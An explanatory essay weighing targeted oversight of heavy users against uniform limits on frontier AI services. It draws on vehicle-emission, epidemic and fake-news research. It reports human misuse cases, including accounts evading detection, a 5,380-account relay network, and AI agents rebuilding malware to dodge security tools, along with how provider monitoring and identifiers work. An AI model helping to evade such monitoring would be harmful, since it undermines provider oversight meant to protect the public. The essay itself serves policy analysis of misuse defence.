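# Targeting heavy users or limiting everyone: how to oversee the use of frontier AI systems

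## How AI services meter, limit and watch their users

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly run them on computers they control and sell access, so they can measure and cap each customer's use and, in many cases, read what the customer and the model write. Most customers want help with ordinary tasks such as code, letters or homework, but a minority want help breaking into networks, running scams or worse. To stop that minority, a company could concentrate its monitoring and restrictions on a few accounts or hold every user to the same limits. It could also reserve the most dangerous capabilities for people whose identity it has checked, without limiting the amount of use.

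Targeting a few users has a precedent in traffic policy. A 2022 study found that a few vehicles cause much of the pollution, and that acting on them cuts emissions far more than restricting vehicles chosen without information about their emissions. AI misuse may not work the same way. Exhaust is itself the harm and can be measured as it leaves the car, but an AI company sees text, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. The account that sends the most requests may also be a legitimate one, such as a hospital's. Accounts are also harder to match to users than number plates are to cars, because one person can hold dozens of accounts and thousands of strangers can share one.

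### Four routes to a model

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude, where a person logs in and types. The provider (the company that runs the model) then holds the login, the conversation and traces such as the internet address, which together can reveal a lot about the user. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, whose operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. One group asked ChatGPT to write comments in the voice of ordinary Americans and uploaded a report on its own plans for evading detection on social media.

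Software developers use the application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. API customers are usually organizations, and the provider identifies each by a key, a secret string that works like a password. Each call to the API is a request. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers bill and limit by the token. Usage telemetry is the provider's record of who used a model, when, how much and for what. It is less detailed for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing. The provider can still check these customers' traffic during processing. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may refuse a suspicious request from a zero-retention customer even after the answer has begun to appear.

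Many firms instead buy their models through a cloud company, which acts as a reseller. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does this review itself, keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and does not pass them to Anthropic. For OpenAI's models, other than the openly downloadable ones, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. AWS also sells a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, and says that Anthropic manages the usage limits there directly. Which company meters a customer's use can therefore depend on which AWS product the customer chose.

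The remaining route is a deployment, a product that another company has built on the model, such as a tutoring app or a customer-service bot. Its users may never learn whose model answers them, and the provider may see only a single account with heavy traffic. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request to tell end users apart. The identifier is a scrambled version of the user's name or email address that stays the same from one request to the next. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, developers can send a similar identifier to Anthropic and Meta.

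OpenAI does not require the identifiers, but developers who omit them risk having their whole organization suspended if OpenAI detects enough suspicious cyber activity. With identifiers, OpenAI may instead suspend only the end user concerned, after human review and warnings. Under its *Safety checks*, OpenAI can block an identifier altogether for clear violations involving biology or chemistry. OpenAI says the developer is then responsible for stopping the blocked person from opening a new account.

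### Accounts and the actors behind them

An account is the login or key under which a provider records use. An actor is the person or organisation behind one or more accounts. A single actor can use thousands of them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

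That makes one actor, one deployment (counting Kimi as a single product), 5,380 accounts and 300,000 requests. Anthropic did not give the number of tokens, but at an assumed 2,000 per request it would be 600 million. The average account sent fewer than six requests a day, about what a student might send. Unless Moonshot spread the traffic very unevenly, ranking accounts by volume would not have picked these out, even though the actor behind them was a very heavy user.

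Judging an account by its volume can also mistake many users for one heavy user. Anthropic traced an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research and found a reseller passing on traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

### What people mean by the same limit for everyone

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a set period. OpenAI uses rate limits to protect the service from abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is flooding the system with requests, which is a different problem from asking one dangerous question. OpenAI sets the limits for organizations and their projects, not for individual users.

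These limits vary widely between customers. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organization in the lowest standard tier may spend up to $500 a month on the API, one in the next tier $1,000 and one in the highest $200,000, while customers on custom terms have no monthly cap. New organizations may start below all of these tiers as a guard against fraud, and they move up automatically as they build a history of use. OpenAI likewise moves an organization to a higher tier once its purchases pass a threshold. The limits therefore rise with use, which is the reverse of a cap meant to restrain heavy users. Anthropic's lowest standard tier also allows at least 1,000 requests a minute on every model listed, far above the six a day sent by the average account in Moonshot's network.

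A proposal to limit everyone equally could mean the same cap for all, for instance 1,000 requests a week. It could mean the same percentage cut, say a fifth off everybody's use. Or it could mean a ban that falls on users regardless of what they do, as when a city lets cars with odd number plates drive on one day and cars with even plates on the next. An AI service could copy that rule with the last digit of an account number. The effects differ widely for three users who send 10, 100 and 10,000 requests a week:

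| Rule | Light user | Regular user | Heavy user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,110 |
| Cap of 1,000 a week | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| Cut of 20% | 8 | 80 | 8,000 | 8,088 |
| Ban on alternate days | 5 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,055 |

The cap is the same for everyone, but in this example it works like a targeted limit because it restricts only the heavy user. Nobody has to select that user or read any prompts. The percentage cut reduces a student's use by the same share as a spammer's. The figures for the alternate-day ban assume that nobody adapts, but someone with one odd-numbered and one even-numbered account could carry on as before.

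### What closer oversight of a few consists of

Providers already practise several forms of concentrated oversight, which means monitoring, checks or restrictions that they apply to a small selected group. The mildest is closer monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and relax them after a period with few or no violations. Human review is a stronger form, in which a person reads what a classifier has flagged.

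A provider can also check who its users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and businesses must also supply a registration number. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorized resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can require users to pass this check to keep their access. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users to expect occasional similar requests.

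Services can also set lower caps for selected users. OpenAI advises developers to set a usage limit for each of their own users, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Under this approach high volume alone can prompt action, whereas most of the other measures start from a broken rule, a flagged prompt or a suspicious connection.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of actors could be far lower, and closer to a small selected group, because a single operation can use thousands of accounts. Some of those banned may have done no harm, since the grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include creating an account from an unsupported location.

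### A heavy tail in numbers

Targeting a few users reduces traffic most when those users account for much of it. Suppose two services each have 100 users who together send 10,000 requests a week. On the first, everybody sends between 50 and 150, so suspending the heaviest user removes at most 1.5% of the traffic. On the second, one user sends 5,500, nine send 300 each and the other ninety send 20 each. Both services average 100 requests per user, but nobody on the second sends close to that number. Suspending the second service's heaviest user removes 55% of its traffic, and suspending the top ten removes 82%. Suspending a user there at random removes 1% on average and usually only 0.2%.

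Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Mean use is then easy to misjudge from a sample. Somebody who studies a random sample of 20 of those 100 users has a four-in-five chance of missing the heaviest user. If that happens, their estimate of mean use will, on average, be less than half the true figure.

The user who sends 5,500 requests does not necessarily do the most harm, and any of the ninety who send 20 could do more. The example would be an argument for targeting if its figures measured harm instead of requests.

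### Why nobody measures harm per user

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. That covers very different things, as Anthropic's cases illustrate:

- Cyberattacks break into or damage computer systems; one Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product caught it.
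- Fraud takes money by deception, as when an app studio in China filled its dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas and advertised the service as fully human.
- Influence operations covertly manipulate public debate, for example through a network of about a thousand fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia.
- Help with weapons is harder to recognise, because the same work on a virus can serve a vaccine or a biological weapon.
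- Illicit distillation is the covert collection of a model's outputs at scale to train a rival model, and at its peak Alibaba's campaign against Claude reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Ranking users by harm would require putting stolen money, misled voters and a small chance of an epidemic on one scale. It would also require measuring how much more damage each actor did with the model's help than they would have done without it, across all their accounts with every provider. Anthropic calls the difference that AI makes "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate uplift case by case, because a usage meter can't show what the same attack would have looked like without AI.

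Providers also cannot see most of the damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different companies' models at different stages, so each company may see only part of an operation. When Anthropic looked for published work by people who had used Claude to write for Russian state media, it found matches ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that had been broadcast. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude. The risk from weapons is even harder to assess, because a year without an attack does not show that the risk was small.

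Researchers have to rely on indirect measures. Anthropic gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to the actors behind 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026. But it chose cases for which it had enough detail, so the sample does not represent even the accounts it caught. For influence operations, investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread. OpenAI put one of the two Chinese campaigns in Category One, meaning that it was on a single platform and there was no evidence that it had spread further. Reach is informative, but it does not show whether a campaign changed minds or votes.

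Public databases of AI incidents start from a harm rather than a user, and they depend on somebody noticing and reporting that harm. Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort the entries in one of them, the AI Incident Database, by severity, and they warn that voluntary reporting introduces some sampling bias. Simon Mylius, who works on that effort, told TIME that the database's lack of structure makes trends very difficult to see. Even with a complete list of incidents, a provider would still have to match each one to an account in its own records.

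## What studies of vehicle emissions found about the worst polluters

Nobody has ranked AI users by harm, but traffic researchers have ranked cars by the pollution they emit. Böhm, Nanni and Pappalardo (2021) ranked private vehicles in London, Rome and Florence in *Gross polluters and vehicles' emissions reduction*, later published in *Nature Sustainability* (2022). They call the highest emitters gross polluters. Several cities have tried to restrict or repair cars, some choosing them by their emissions and some by the last digit of the number plate, and the results depended heavily on how drivers responded.

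### Emissions in London, Rome and Florence

The study used GPS data that a company collects for insurers from 16,715 cars and other light vehicles. The company covers at least 2% of registered vehicles, and its customers are representative of city traffic. Each device sends the vehicle's position about once a minute while it is moving. The vehicles made 423,018 trips in January 2017.

From consecutive positions Böhm and colleagues worked out speed and acceleration, dropping any stretch with two minutes or more between points. They then estimated the emissions at each remaining point with a formula:

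E = f₁ + f₂v + f₃v² + f₄a + f₅a² + f₆va

Here v is speed and a is acceleration. The constants f₁ to f₆ depend on the pollutant and the vehicle's fuel (petrol, diesel or liquefied petroleum gas). For two of the pollutants, the constants also change when the vehicle slows down sharply enough. Adding up the emissions at every point gave each vehicle's monthly totals for carbon dioxide (CO2), nitrogen oxides, fine particles and volatile organic compounds.

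| | London | Rome | Florence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2,745 | 9,188 | 4,782 |
| Share of CO2 from the top 10% | 38.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| Rank correlation of CO2 with travel time | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Cut in CO2 from electrifying the top 1% | about 6% | about 10% | about 10% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every vehicle emits the same amount and approaches 1 when a single vehicle emits everything. It was above 0.55 for every pollutant in every city. It stayed above 0.5 when the researchers repeated the calculation on random subsamples as small as a tenth of the vehicles, and it barely changed between seasons. But the coefficient describes the distribution as a whole, so the vehicles that emit the most in winter may not be the ones that emit the most in summer. A city would want to know whether they are the same before singling them out.

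According to a blog post about the study, *The (un)bearable heaviness of vehicle emissions*, the top 10% of vehicles produce more than half of emissions in all three cities. For CO2, this is true only in Rome. London's distribution also has a different shape from those of Rome and Florence, which were best fit by a truncated power law, in which the probability of a total x is proportional to x^(−α)e^(−λx). The power of x allows a few vehicles to emit many times the typical amount, while the exponential factor makes extremely high totals very unlikely. The fitted values were α = 1.13 and λ = 0.00104 for Rome, and α = 2.12 and λ = 0.00145 for Florence.

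For London, Böhm and colleagues rejected a power law and fitted a stretched exponential, proportional to x^(β−1)e^(−λx^β), with β = 1.26 and λ = 0.00057. They describe all three cities as heavy-tailed, but London is a weak case, because statisticians usually reserve the term for tails that fall off more slowly than an exponential, and with β above 1 the fitted curve falls off faster. A plain exponential distribution would give the top 10% about 33% of the total, not far below London's 38.5%. The researchers suggest that Londoners use private cars less intensively. Driving is also physically limited to 24 hours a day per car, while software has no similar limit except its rate limit.

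### What the two simulations compare

The best-known result comes from a simulation that made some vehicles electric, with zero emissions. In Rome and Florence, electrifying the top 1% of gross polluters cut CO2 as much as electrifying 10% of vehicles at random. In London, it cut CO2 only about six times as much as electrifying a random 1%.

That result is arithmetic and uses no separate evidence about drivers or policies. Cutting a vehicle's emissions to zero lowers the city's total by the amount it used to emit, so electrifying the top 1% of vehicles removes exactly their share of the total. Electrifying a random 1% removes about 1%. The returns shrink as a city moves down the ranking, and the researchers fitted a curve to this as well. With their values for Rome, the curve gives a cut of about 12% for the first 1% of vehicles, 49% for the first 10% and 91% for the first half.

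They also looked at individual streets in one district of Rome. Electrifying a random 10% of vehicles cut CO2 by at least 0.01 grams per metre on 18 roads. Electrifying the most polluting 3% did so on 53 roads, and electrifying the most polluting 10% did so on 107.

The other simulation has some drivers work from home. The researchers took a vehicle's most frequent stopping place as home and the next most frequent as work, and deleted the trips between them. They could identify both places for 55% of vehicles in London, 31% in Rome and 16% in Florence. Having the top 1% of gross polluters work from home cut emissions as much as having the drivers of about 4% of vehicles, chosen at random, do so. The advantage of targeting gross polluters is smaller than with electrification, presumably because those who stop commuting still make their other trips.

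Both simulations assume that the city knows exactly which vehicles to choose. The researchers ranked vehicles by the same estimates they then used to count the savings, so the list could not include a clean car or miss a dirty one by mistake. The simulations also assume that other drivers do not fill the emptier roads and that people who work from home do not use their cars for something else.

The comparison with random choice is the assumption that matters most for AI. Böhm and colleagues conclude that banning cars with odd or even number plates does less than targeting a few gross polluters, but they did not simulate such a ban. If nobody adapted, a ban that kept half of all cars off the road each day would cut emissions by about half, several times more than electrifying the top 1%, though it would inconvenience everybody. The simulations support only the claim that targeting achieves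 more *per vehicle restricted*. They also did not include a cap on everyone's driving, which would have mainly affected the people who drive most.

### Cars driven a lot and cars that are dirty per kilometre

A vehicle's total emissions are the distance it covers multiplied by what it emits per kilometre, so it can become a gross polluter by driving a lot or by emitting a lot per kilometre. Suppose a taxi emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and drives 6,000 kilometres in a month, while an old van emits 1 gram per kilometre and drives 400. The taxi emits 600 grams and the van 400, so a ranking by monthly total puts the taxi first, although the van emits ten times as much per kilometre. Repairing the van could remove most of its emissions, but the taxi may have nothing wrong with it.

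The GPS study mostly measures how much each vehicle is driven. Its formula leaves out a vehicle's age and state of repair, so two petrol cars driven the same way get the same estimate even if one has lost its catalytic converter, which turns toxic exhaust gases into less harmful ones. This omission matters less for CO2, which depends on the fuel burned, than for the pollutants a converter removes.

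The correlations with travel time fit this reading. They are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of vehicles on two lists, with 1 meaning an identical order. London's 0.98 means that ranking cars by hours on the road gives almost the same list as ranking them by estimated CO2. Part of this match comes from the method, because a car that is out for longer sends more points and its estimated total is a sum over those points. Florence's 0.48 is much lower, perhaps partly because the researchers had to discard 70% of the points there, against 1.4% in London.

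Gross polluters also tended to be the more predictable drivers, who kept returning to the same few places. When the researchers split vehicles into predictable and erratic groups, the average predictable driver emitted 6.4 times as much CO2 as the average erratic one in London and more than twice as much in Rome and Florence. The researchers suggest that some of these people may have to drive because public transport serves their home or workplace badly. But predictability is far too broad a criterion for finding the worst 1%, since the predictable group includes 72% of the London vehicles in that analysis, half of those in Rome and 35% of those in Florence.

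The cars driven most are only sometimes the dirtiest. *Vintage-specific driving restrictions* (Barahona, Gallego and Montero, 2019) found that cars in Chile average about 12,000 miles in their first year and about 250 fewer with each additional year of age. Older models emit far more per mile, so the dirtiest cars there are driven less than the clean ones. Taxis can be both heavily driven and dirty, because constant use wears out their emission controls. *Effective emissions reduction of high-mileage fleets* (Huang, Lee and colleagues) studied a repair scheme for Hong Kong's taxis, which make up about 2% of the city's licensed vehicles but contribute disproportionately to its air pollution.

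### What a roadside sensor can tell about a car

Guenther and colleagues (1994), in *Emissions from 200 000 vehicles*, used a roadside device that measures a passing car's exhaust in under a second. It reports carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons per litre of fuel, so the readings don't account for how far the car drives. Typically, less than 10% of a fleet produced half of the emissions. In the United States, most of these gross polluters had tampered emission controls, and the researchers concluded that finding and repairing such vehicles was the cheapest way to cut emissions further.

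The method's weakness is that a car's emissions vary from second to second, so a clean car can emit a burst of pollution as it pulls away and a dirty one can look clean while it cruises. Huang, Surawski and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating effectiveness of vehicle emission control programs targeting high-emitters*, checked how much this matters for light diesel vans in Hong Kong. They compared roadside readings of 31,348 vehicles with laboratory tests of 183 others, which ran on rollers through a 200-second cycle of different driving conditions.

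| Share of emissions from the dirtiest 10% | Roadside readings | Full test cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 70% | 37% |
| Hydrocarbons | 61% | 29% |
| Nitric oxide | 32% | 27% |

When split into single seconds, the laboratory data were about as skewed as the roadside data. Only around half of the highest 10% of these one-second readings came from the dirtiest 10% of vans. Much of the skew in the roadside data therefore came from differences between moments rather than between vans, and a programme that acted on single readings would have targeted many of the wrong vans. Over the full cycle, the dirtiest 10% still emitted roughly three times their proportional share, so targeting them could reduce emissions, but by less than the earlier studies had implied.

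Böhm and colleagues present their GPS method as an answer to this objection, because it follows a car through all its trips. It does answer the part about snapshots, but it could not detect a broken catalytic converter. The laboratory tests could, but they did not count the distance each car drove.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024) reports from Scotland that the chance of correctly identifying a defective or manipulated truck rises exponentially with the number of measurements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are dirty, and that a dirty vehicle gives a high reading 50% of the time and a clean one does 10% of the time. Acting on a single high reading flags 50 dirty vehicles and 90 clean ones. Acting only on two high readings in a row flags 25 dirty vehicles and 9 clean ones, if the readings are independent. The second list is much more accurate, but it misses three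 quarters of the dirty vehicles. Laboratory tests avoid this trade-off, but Qiu (2022) points out that they are too expensive to use on more than a very small number of vehicles.

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide which pollutant to count and how much of it makes a vehicle a gross polluter. Shafizadeh and Niemeier (2004), in *Analysis of gross polluter cutpoints*, found that earlier studies had defined gross polluters inconsistently and with little justification. They then examined one month of California's compulsory inspections. To account for half of the emissions in one of the tests, the state would have had to label the worst 4% of vehicles as gross polluters for carbon monoxide, 15% for nitrogen oxides and 17% for hydrocarbons.

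The worst polluters also differed by pollutant. Under California's existing limits, about 20,700 vehicles were gross polluters for hydrocarbons and about 30,000 for carbon monoxide, but only some 12,500 exceeded the limits for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitric oxide. Raising the share of hydrocarbon emissions covered fourfold, from 13% to half, would have required labelling six times as many vehicles. Similarly, the AI accounts most involved in fraud need not be those most involved in cyberattacks.

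Hong Kong targets high-emitting vehicles by finding them with roadside sensors and ordering their owners to have them repaired and tested in a laboratory. According to Scimex's *Remote sensing technology reduces urban air pollution*, 96.3% of these vehicles passed after repair, 1.4% failed and 2.3% never took the test, and the city cancelled 558 licences. The study behind these figures, *Rapid detection of high-emitting vehicles by on-road remote sensing technology improves urban air quality*, found a significant and continuing fall in pollution at the roadside and more widely.

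Its first author, Yuhan Huang, also led the earlier comparison of roadside and laboratory readings. In that paper, Huang's team expected sensors to have a limited effect on total emissions, because a city must set the threshold high to avoid false accusations and would then catch only the worst vehicles. They still considered sensors a useful supplement to other measures. Unlike the GPS simulations, the programme gave owners a second, more accurate measurement in a laboratory before they lost a licence. Owners usually had the vehicle repaired and kept it on the road.

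### Mexico City's ban by number plate

Since 1989 Mexico City has banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday each week, under a programme called *Hoy No Circula* ("today it does not circulate"). The last digit of the number plate determines the day, regardless of how much the car pollutes. The programme initially covered 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 on any one weekday.

Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, examined hourly records from air monitoring stations and found no evidence that the city's driving ban had improved the air, for any of the pollutants or with any of the statistical methods he tried. *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, an account of the research in the environmental policy magazine *Resources*, adds that pollution rose at weekends and late at night relative to weekdays, as one would expect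 if drivers moved trips to hours when the ban did not apply.

Households could easily get around the ban by buying a second car with a different last digit on its plate, and the number of vehicles in circulation went up. Most of the added vehicles were used cars from other parts of the country, which tended to have high emissions. Other people took taxis, which were exempt and at the time among the dirtiest vehicles in the city. There was no sign of the hoped-for switch to the metro and buses. A rough calculation in Resources put the ban's cost to vehicle owners at over $300 million a year, or about $130 each.

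In 2008 the city extended the ban to Saturdays and expected pollution to fall by around 15%. A later study in *Scientific Reports* found little evidence of improvement, according to Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air*.

Böhm and colleagues cite plate bans as the uninformed alternative to targeting. The lack of information was only part of why Mexico City's ban failed. If drivers had not adapted, banning a fifth of the cars should have noticeably reduced weekday driving, whichever cars they were. But the ban applied to each plate, and a household could get another plate, much as an AI user can open another account. A rule aimed only at gross polluters would have the same flaw if their owners could replace one dirty car with another.

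### Santiago's exemption for cleaner cars

Santiago introduced a similar ban in 1986, but the Chilean government changed it in 1992. From 1993 every new car needed a catalytic converter to drive in the city, and cars that had one became exempt from the weekly ban. Drivers could now escape the ban by buying a cleaner car, which made a second old one less attractive. In a 2020 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Barahona and colleagues found no evidence in household surveys that people had bought extra cars to get around the ban.

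They measured the effect by comparing 1992 cars with 1993 cars, which were otherwise much alike. In 2006, for every 1992 car in a Santiago municipality, there were 2.68 in a similar municipality elsewhere in Chile, but for every 1993 car in Santiago there were only 0.75 elsewhere. Newspaper advertisements from 1988 to 2000 showed that buyers paid roughly 6.5% more for a car with a converter, which suggests they took the ban seriously.

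The researchers estimate that the policy lowered carbon monoxide emissions from cars in Santiago by 20 to 27% in 2006, and hydrocarbons by 13 to 20%. A good part of this was displacement, since old cars that left the capital kept polluting in other parts of the country. But emissions do almost nine times as much damage in Santiago as elsewhere, so moving the cars still helped, and the researchers put the net fall in harm from carbon monoxide at 15 to 21%. *On the geography of vintage-specific restrictions* (Fardella, Barahona and colleagues, 2023) also finds that such rules send some of the restricted cars outside the area they cover. An AI company that bans a user may likewise only move that user to a competitor, and there is no reason to expect the user to do less harm there.

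Barahona and colleagues then built a model of the car market to compare policies, measuring each against the benefit to society of an ideal policy. A complete ban on cars at least 16 years old achieved 51% of that benefit. Banning all cars one day a week made society worse off by an amount equal to 92% of it, even though the model left out second cars. A uniform ban prevents useful trips in clean cars and lowers the price of old cars, which keeps them on the road longer.

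They conclude that a restriction should influence which car people drive, not how many miles they drive. A car's year of manufacture indicates its emissions only roughly, because some old cars are in good condition and some newer ones are not. But the year is already on record, and drivers can change it only by changing cars. Santiago could therefore target dirty vehicles without measuring each car's exhaust or limiting people who drove clean cars a lot.

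### One fuel tax for all cars

A fuel tax is also a uniform rule, but drivers cannot avoid it by getting a second number plate, and it costs people more the more they drive. However, a litre of fuel does far more damage in some engines than in others. In *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2018) estimated that even the best possible uniform tax would remove less than a third of the deadweight loss from local pollution. Deadweight loss here is the net loss to society from driving that does more harm to others than it is worth to the driver.

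For example, suppose nine cars each cause 20 cents of harm per gallon and a tenth causes $2.20. An ideal tax would charge each car for its own harm. If all ten respond equally to price, the best single rate is the average, 40 cents, which is twice what the nine clean cars should pay and less than a fifth of what the dirty one should. The loss from each car grows with the square of the gap between its harm and its tax. These squares add up to 5.2 without a tax and 3.6 with the 40-cent tax, so the uniform tax removes only 31% of the loss. If every car caused 40 cents of harm, the same tax would remove all of the loss.

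*Cleaning the Bathwater with the Baby*, a related working paper by Knittel and Sandler, found that drivers of dirtier vehicles change their mileage more in response to price than drivers of cleaner ones. A uniform price can therefore restrain the worst vehicles somewhat more than the others without anyone having to identify them.

In the Santiago model, a fuel tax achieved 50% of the ideal benefit at first, when people could change only how much they drove. Its contribution fell to 16% in the longer run, because a fuel tax gives people little reason to buy a cleaner car. The ban on old cars eventually achieved 51%, or 61% when combined with the fuel tax. An annual registration fee that varied with a car's age did better, at 79%, because it could charge each age group for roughly the harm it caused instead of relying on a single cutoff at 16 years.

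## The case for concentrating oversight on a few users

The first argument for concentrating oversight on a few AI users is that reviewers are scarce. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 do harm, and enough staff to investigate 5,000 accounts a month. If the staff pick accounts at random, they will find about five of the harmful ones. If an automatic filter picks the 5,000 and catches half of the harmful accounts, they will find 500. Nine in ten of the accounts they investigate will still be harmless, but they will find a hundred times as many harmful accounts in the same number of hours.

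A limit on everyone would also restrict the 999,000 harmless accounts, which prevents no harm. If the limit takes an hour of useful work a month from each of those users, they lose nearly a million hours a month in total. With the filter, strangers would look at the accounts of 4,500 harmless users, many of whom would never notice.

The case for concentrating oversight assumes that a few accounts cause most of the harm and that the provider can identify them. Research on epidemics, online misinformation and crime shows that harm is often concentrated, but researchers have had much more trouble identifying the people responsible in advance.

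### Superspreaders

During the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, some people infected many others. Epidemiologists describe transmission with two numbers. R is the mean number of people each case infects, and k, the dispersion parameter, measures how evenly transmission is spread across cases. The smaller k is, the larger the share of infections caused by a few people.

In the model, each infected person has their own level of infectiousness, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R and shape k. The number of people they infect then follows a Poisson distribution with that level as its mean. The result is a negative binomial distribution, in which a case infects nobody with probability (1 + R/k)^(−k). With R = 2.5 and k = 0.1, 72% of cases infect nobody. If everybody were equally infectious, the share would be 8%.

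Now compare two policies that both halve R. One halves everybody's infectiousness, as masks might, and the other completely isolates half of the cases, chosen at random. To see which is better at preventing an outbreak, let q be the probability that a chain of infections starting from one person eventually dies out. For that to happen, everyone whom the person infects must also start a chain that dies out, which gives an equation for q. With R = 3 and k = 1, the results are:

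| Policy | Mean infections per case | Equation for q | Chance of a lasting outbreak (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3 | q = 1/(1 + 3(1 − q)) | 2/3 |
| Halve everybody's infectiousness | 1.5 | q = 1/(1 + 1.5(1 − q)) | 1/3 |
| Isolate a random half of cases | 1.5 | q = 1/2 + (1/2)/(1 + 3(1 − q)) | 1/6 |

Isolation does twice as well, even though both policies leave the same average number of infections per case, because half of all cases then infect no one and a new chain of infections is likely to end early. The advantage disappears once either policy lowers that average to one, since every chain then dies out eventually.

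The argument so far has not required anyone to identify a superspreader. Health authorities would gain much more if they could isolate the most infectious people, but how much depends on k. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimates k at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of transmission. Isolating exactly those people would reduce R from 2.5 to 0.5 and end the epidemic. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* estimates k at 0.70 from data on 9,120 confirmed cases in China. At that value, the most infectious 10% cause only about 38% of transmission, and isolating them would leave R at about 1.5, so the epidemic would keep growing. The second paper concludes that control measures had to reach almost every case.

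The result about random isolation probably does not carry over to AI misuse, because it depends on chains of infection, and fraud victims, for example, do not usually become fraudsters. Without such chains, halving every user's harm has the same expected effect as blocking a random half of users, and there is no threshold below which the problem dies out by itself. Published ways around a model's safeguards are a partial exception, since others can copy them and pass them on.

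The gain from removing the worst few does carry over, with the same arithmetic as in the vehicle simulations and the same assumption that somebody knows whom to remove. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, who reviewed ways of modelling differences in infectiousness, point out that the SARS superspreaders shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them in advance. Chance makes identification even harder, because some people who infect many others are no more infectious than average.

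### Supersharers of false news

Social media companies are in a better position, since they can see who posts what. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed 16,442 accounts matched to American voter records. They counted a link as fake news if it led to an outlet that looks like a news organization but lacks the editorial standards of one. About 16 accounts, or 0.1%, posted 79.8% of these links.

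A platform could have identified the accounts behind most fake news links just by counting how many political links each account shared, from any source. The top 38 accounts by that count had posted 49% of all political links and 82% of those to fake news. But fake news made up 6.7% of the panel's political links overall, which implies that only about 11% of the political links from those 38 accounts were to fake news. Suspending them for posting a lot would mostly have removed links to ordinary news.

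Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with 664,391 registered voters. This time 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news. The researchers call them supersharers. About 5% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. On average, supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to these followers from accounts they followed.

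Few of these people looked like professional manipulators. Their average age was 58, and at most 7% of them were bots. They relied mostly on persistent manual retweeting, which may be why many escaped Twitter's purges of inauthentic accounts. They also tended to be older than other users and were more likely to be women and registered Republicans. A rule based only on behaviour would therefore have affected some groups more than others, and many of those affected would probably have suspected a political motive.

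In the supplementary materials, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues compared a targeted policy with a uniform one. The targeted policy used August's data to pick the 1,639 people who had shared 80% of that month's fake news. Suspending them would have removed 67% of the fake news that the panel shared from September to November. The drop is fairly small, so August's worst sharers largely remained the worst in the following months. The vehicle study did not report whether the same was true of gross polluters.

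The uniform policy was a daily limit on retweets:

| Limit per day | Supersharers affected | Heaviest sharers of other political news affected | Random panel members affected | Supersharers' fake news removed | Supersharers' other tweets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 47.7% | 0.9% | 42.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 0.01% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

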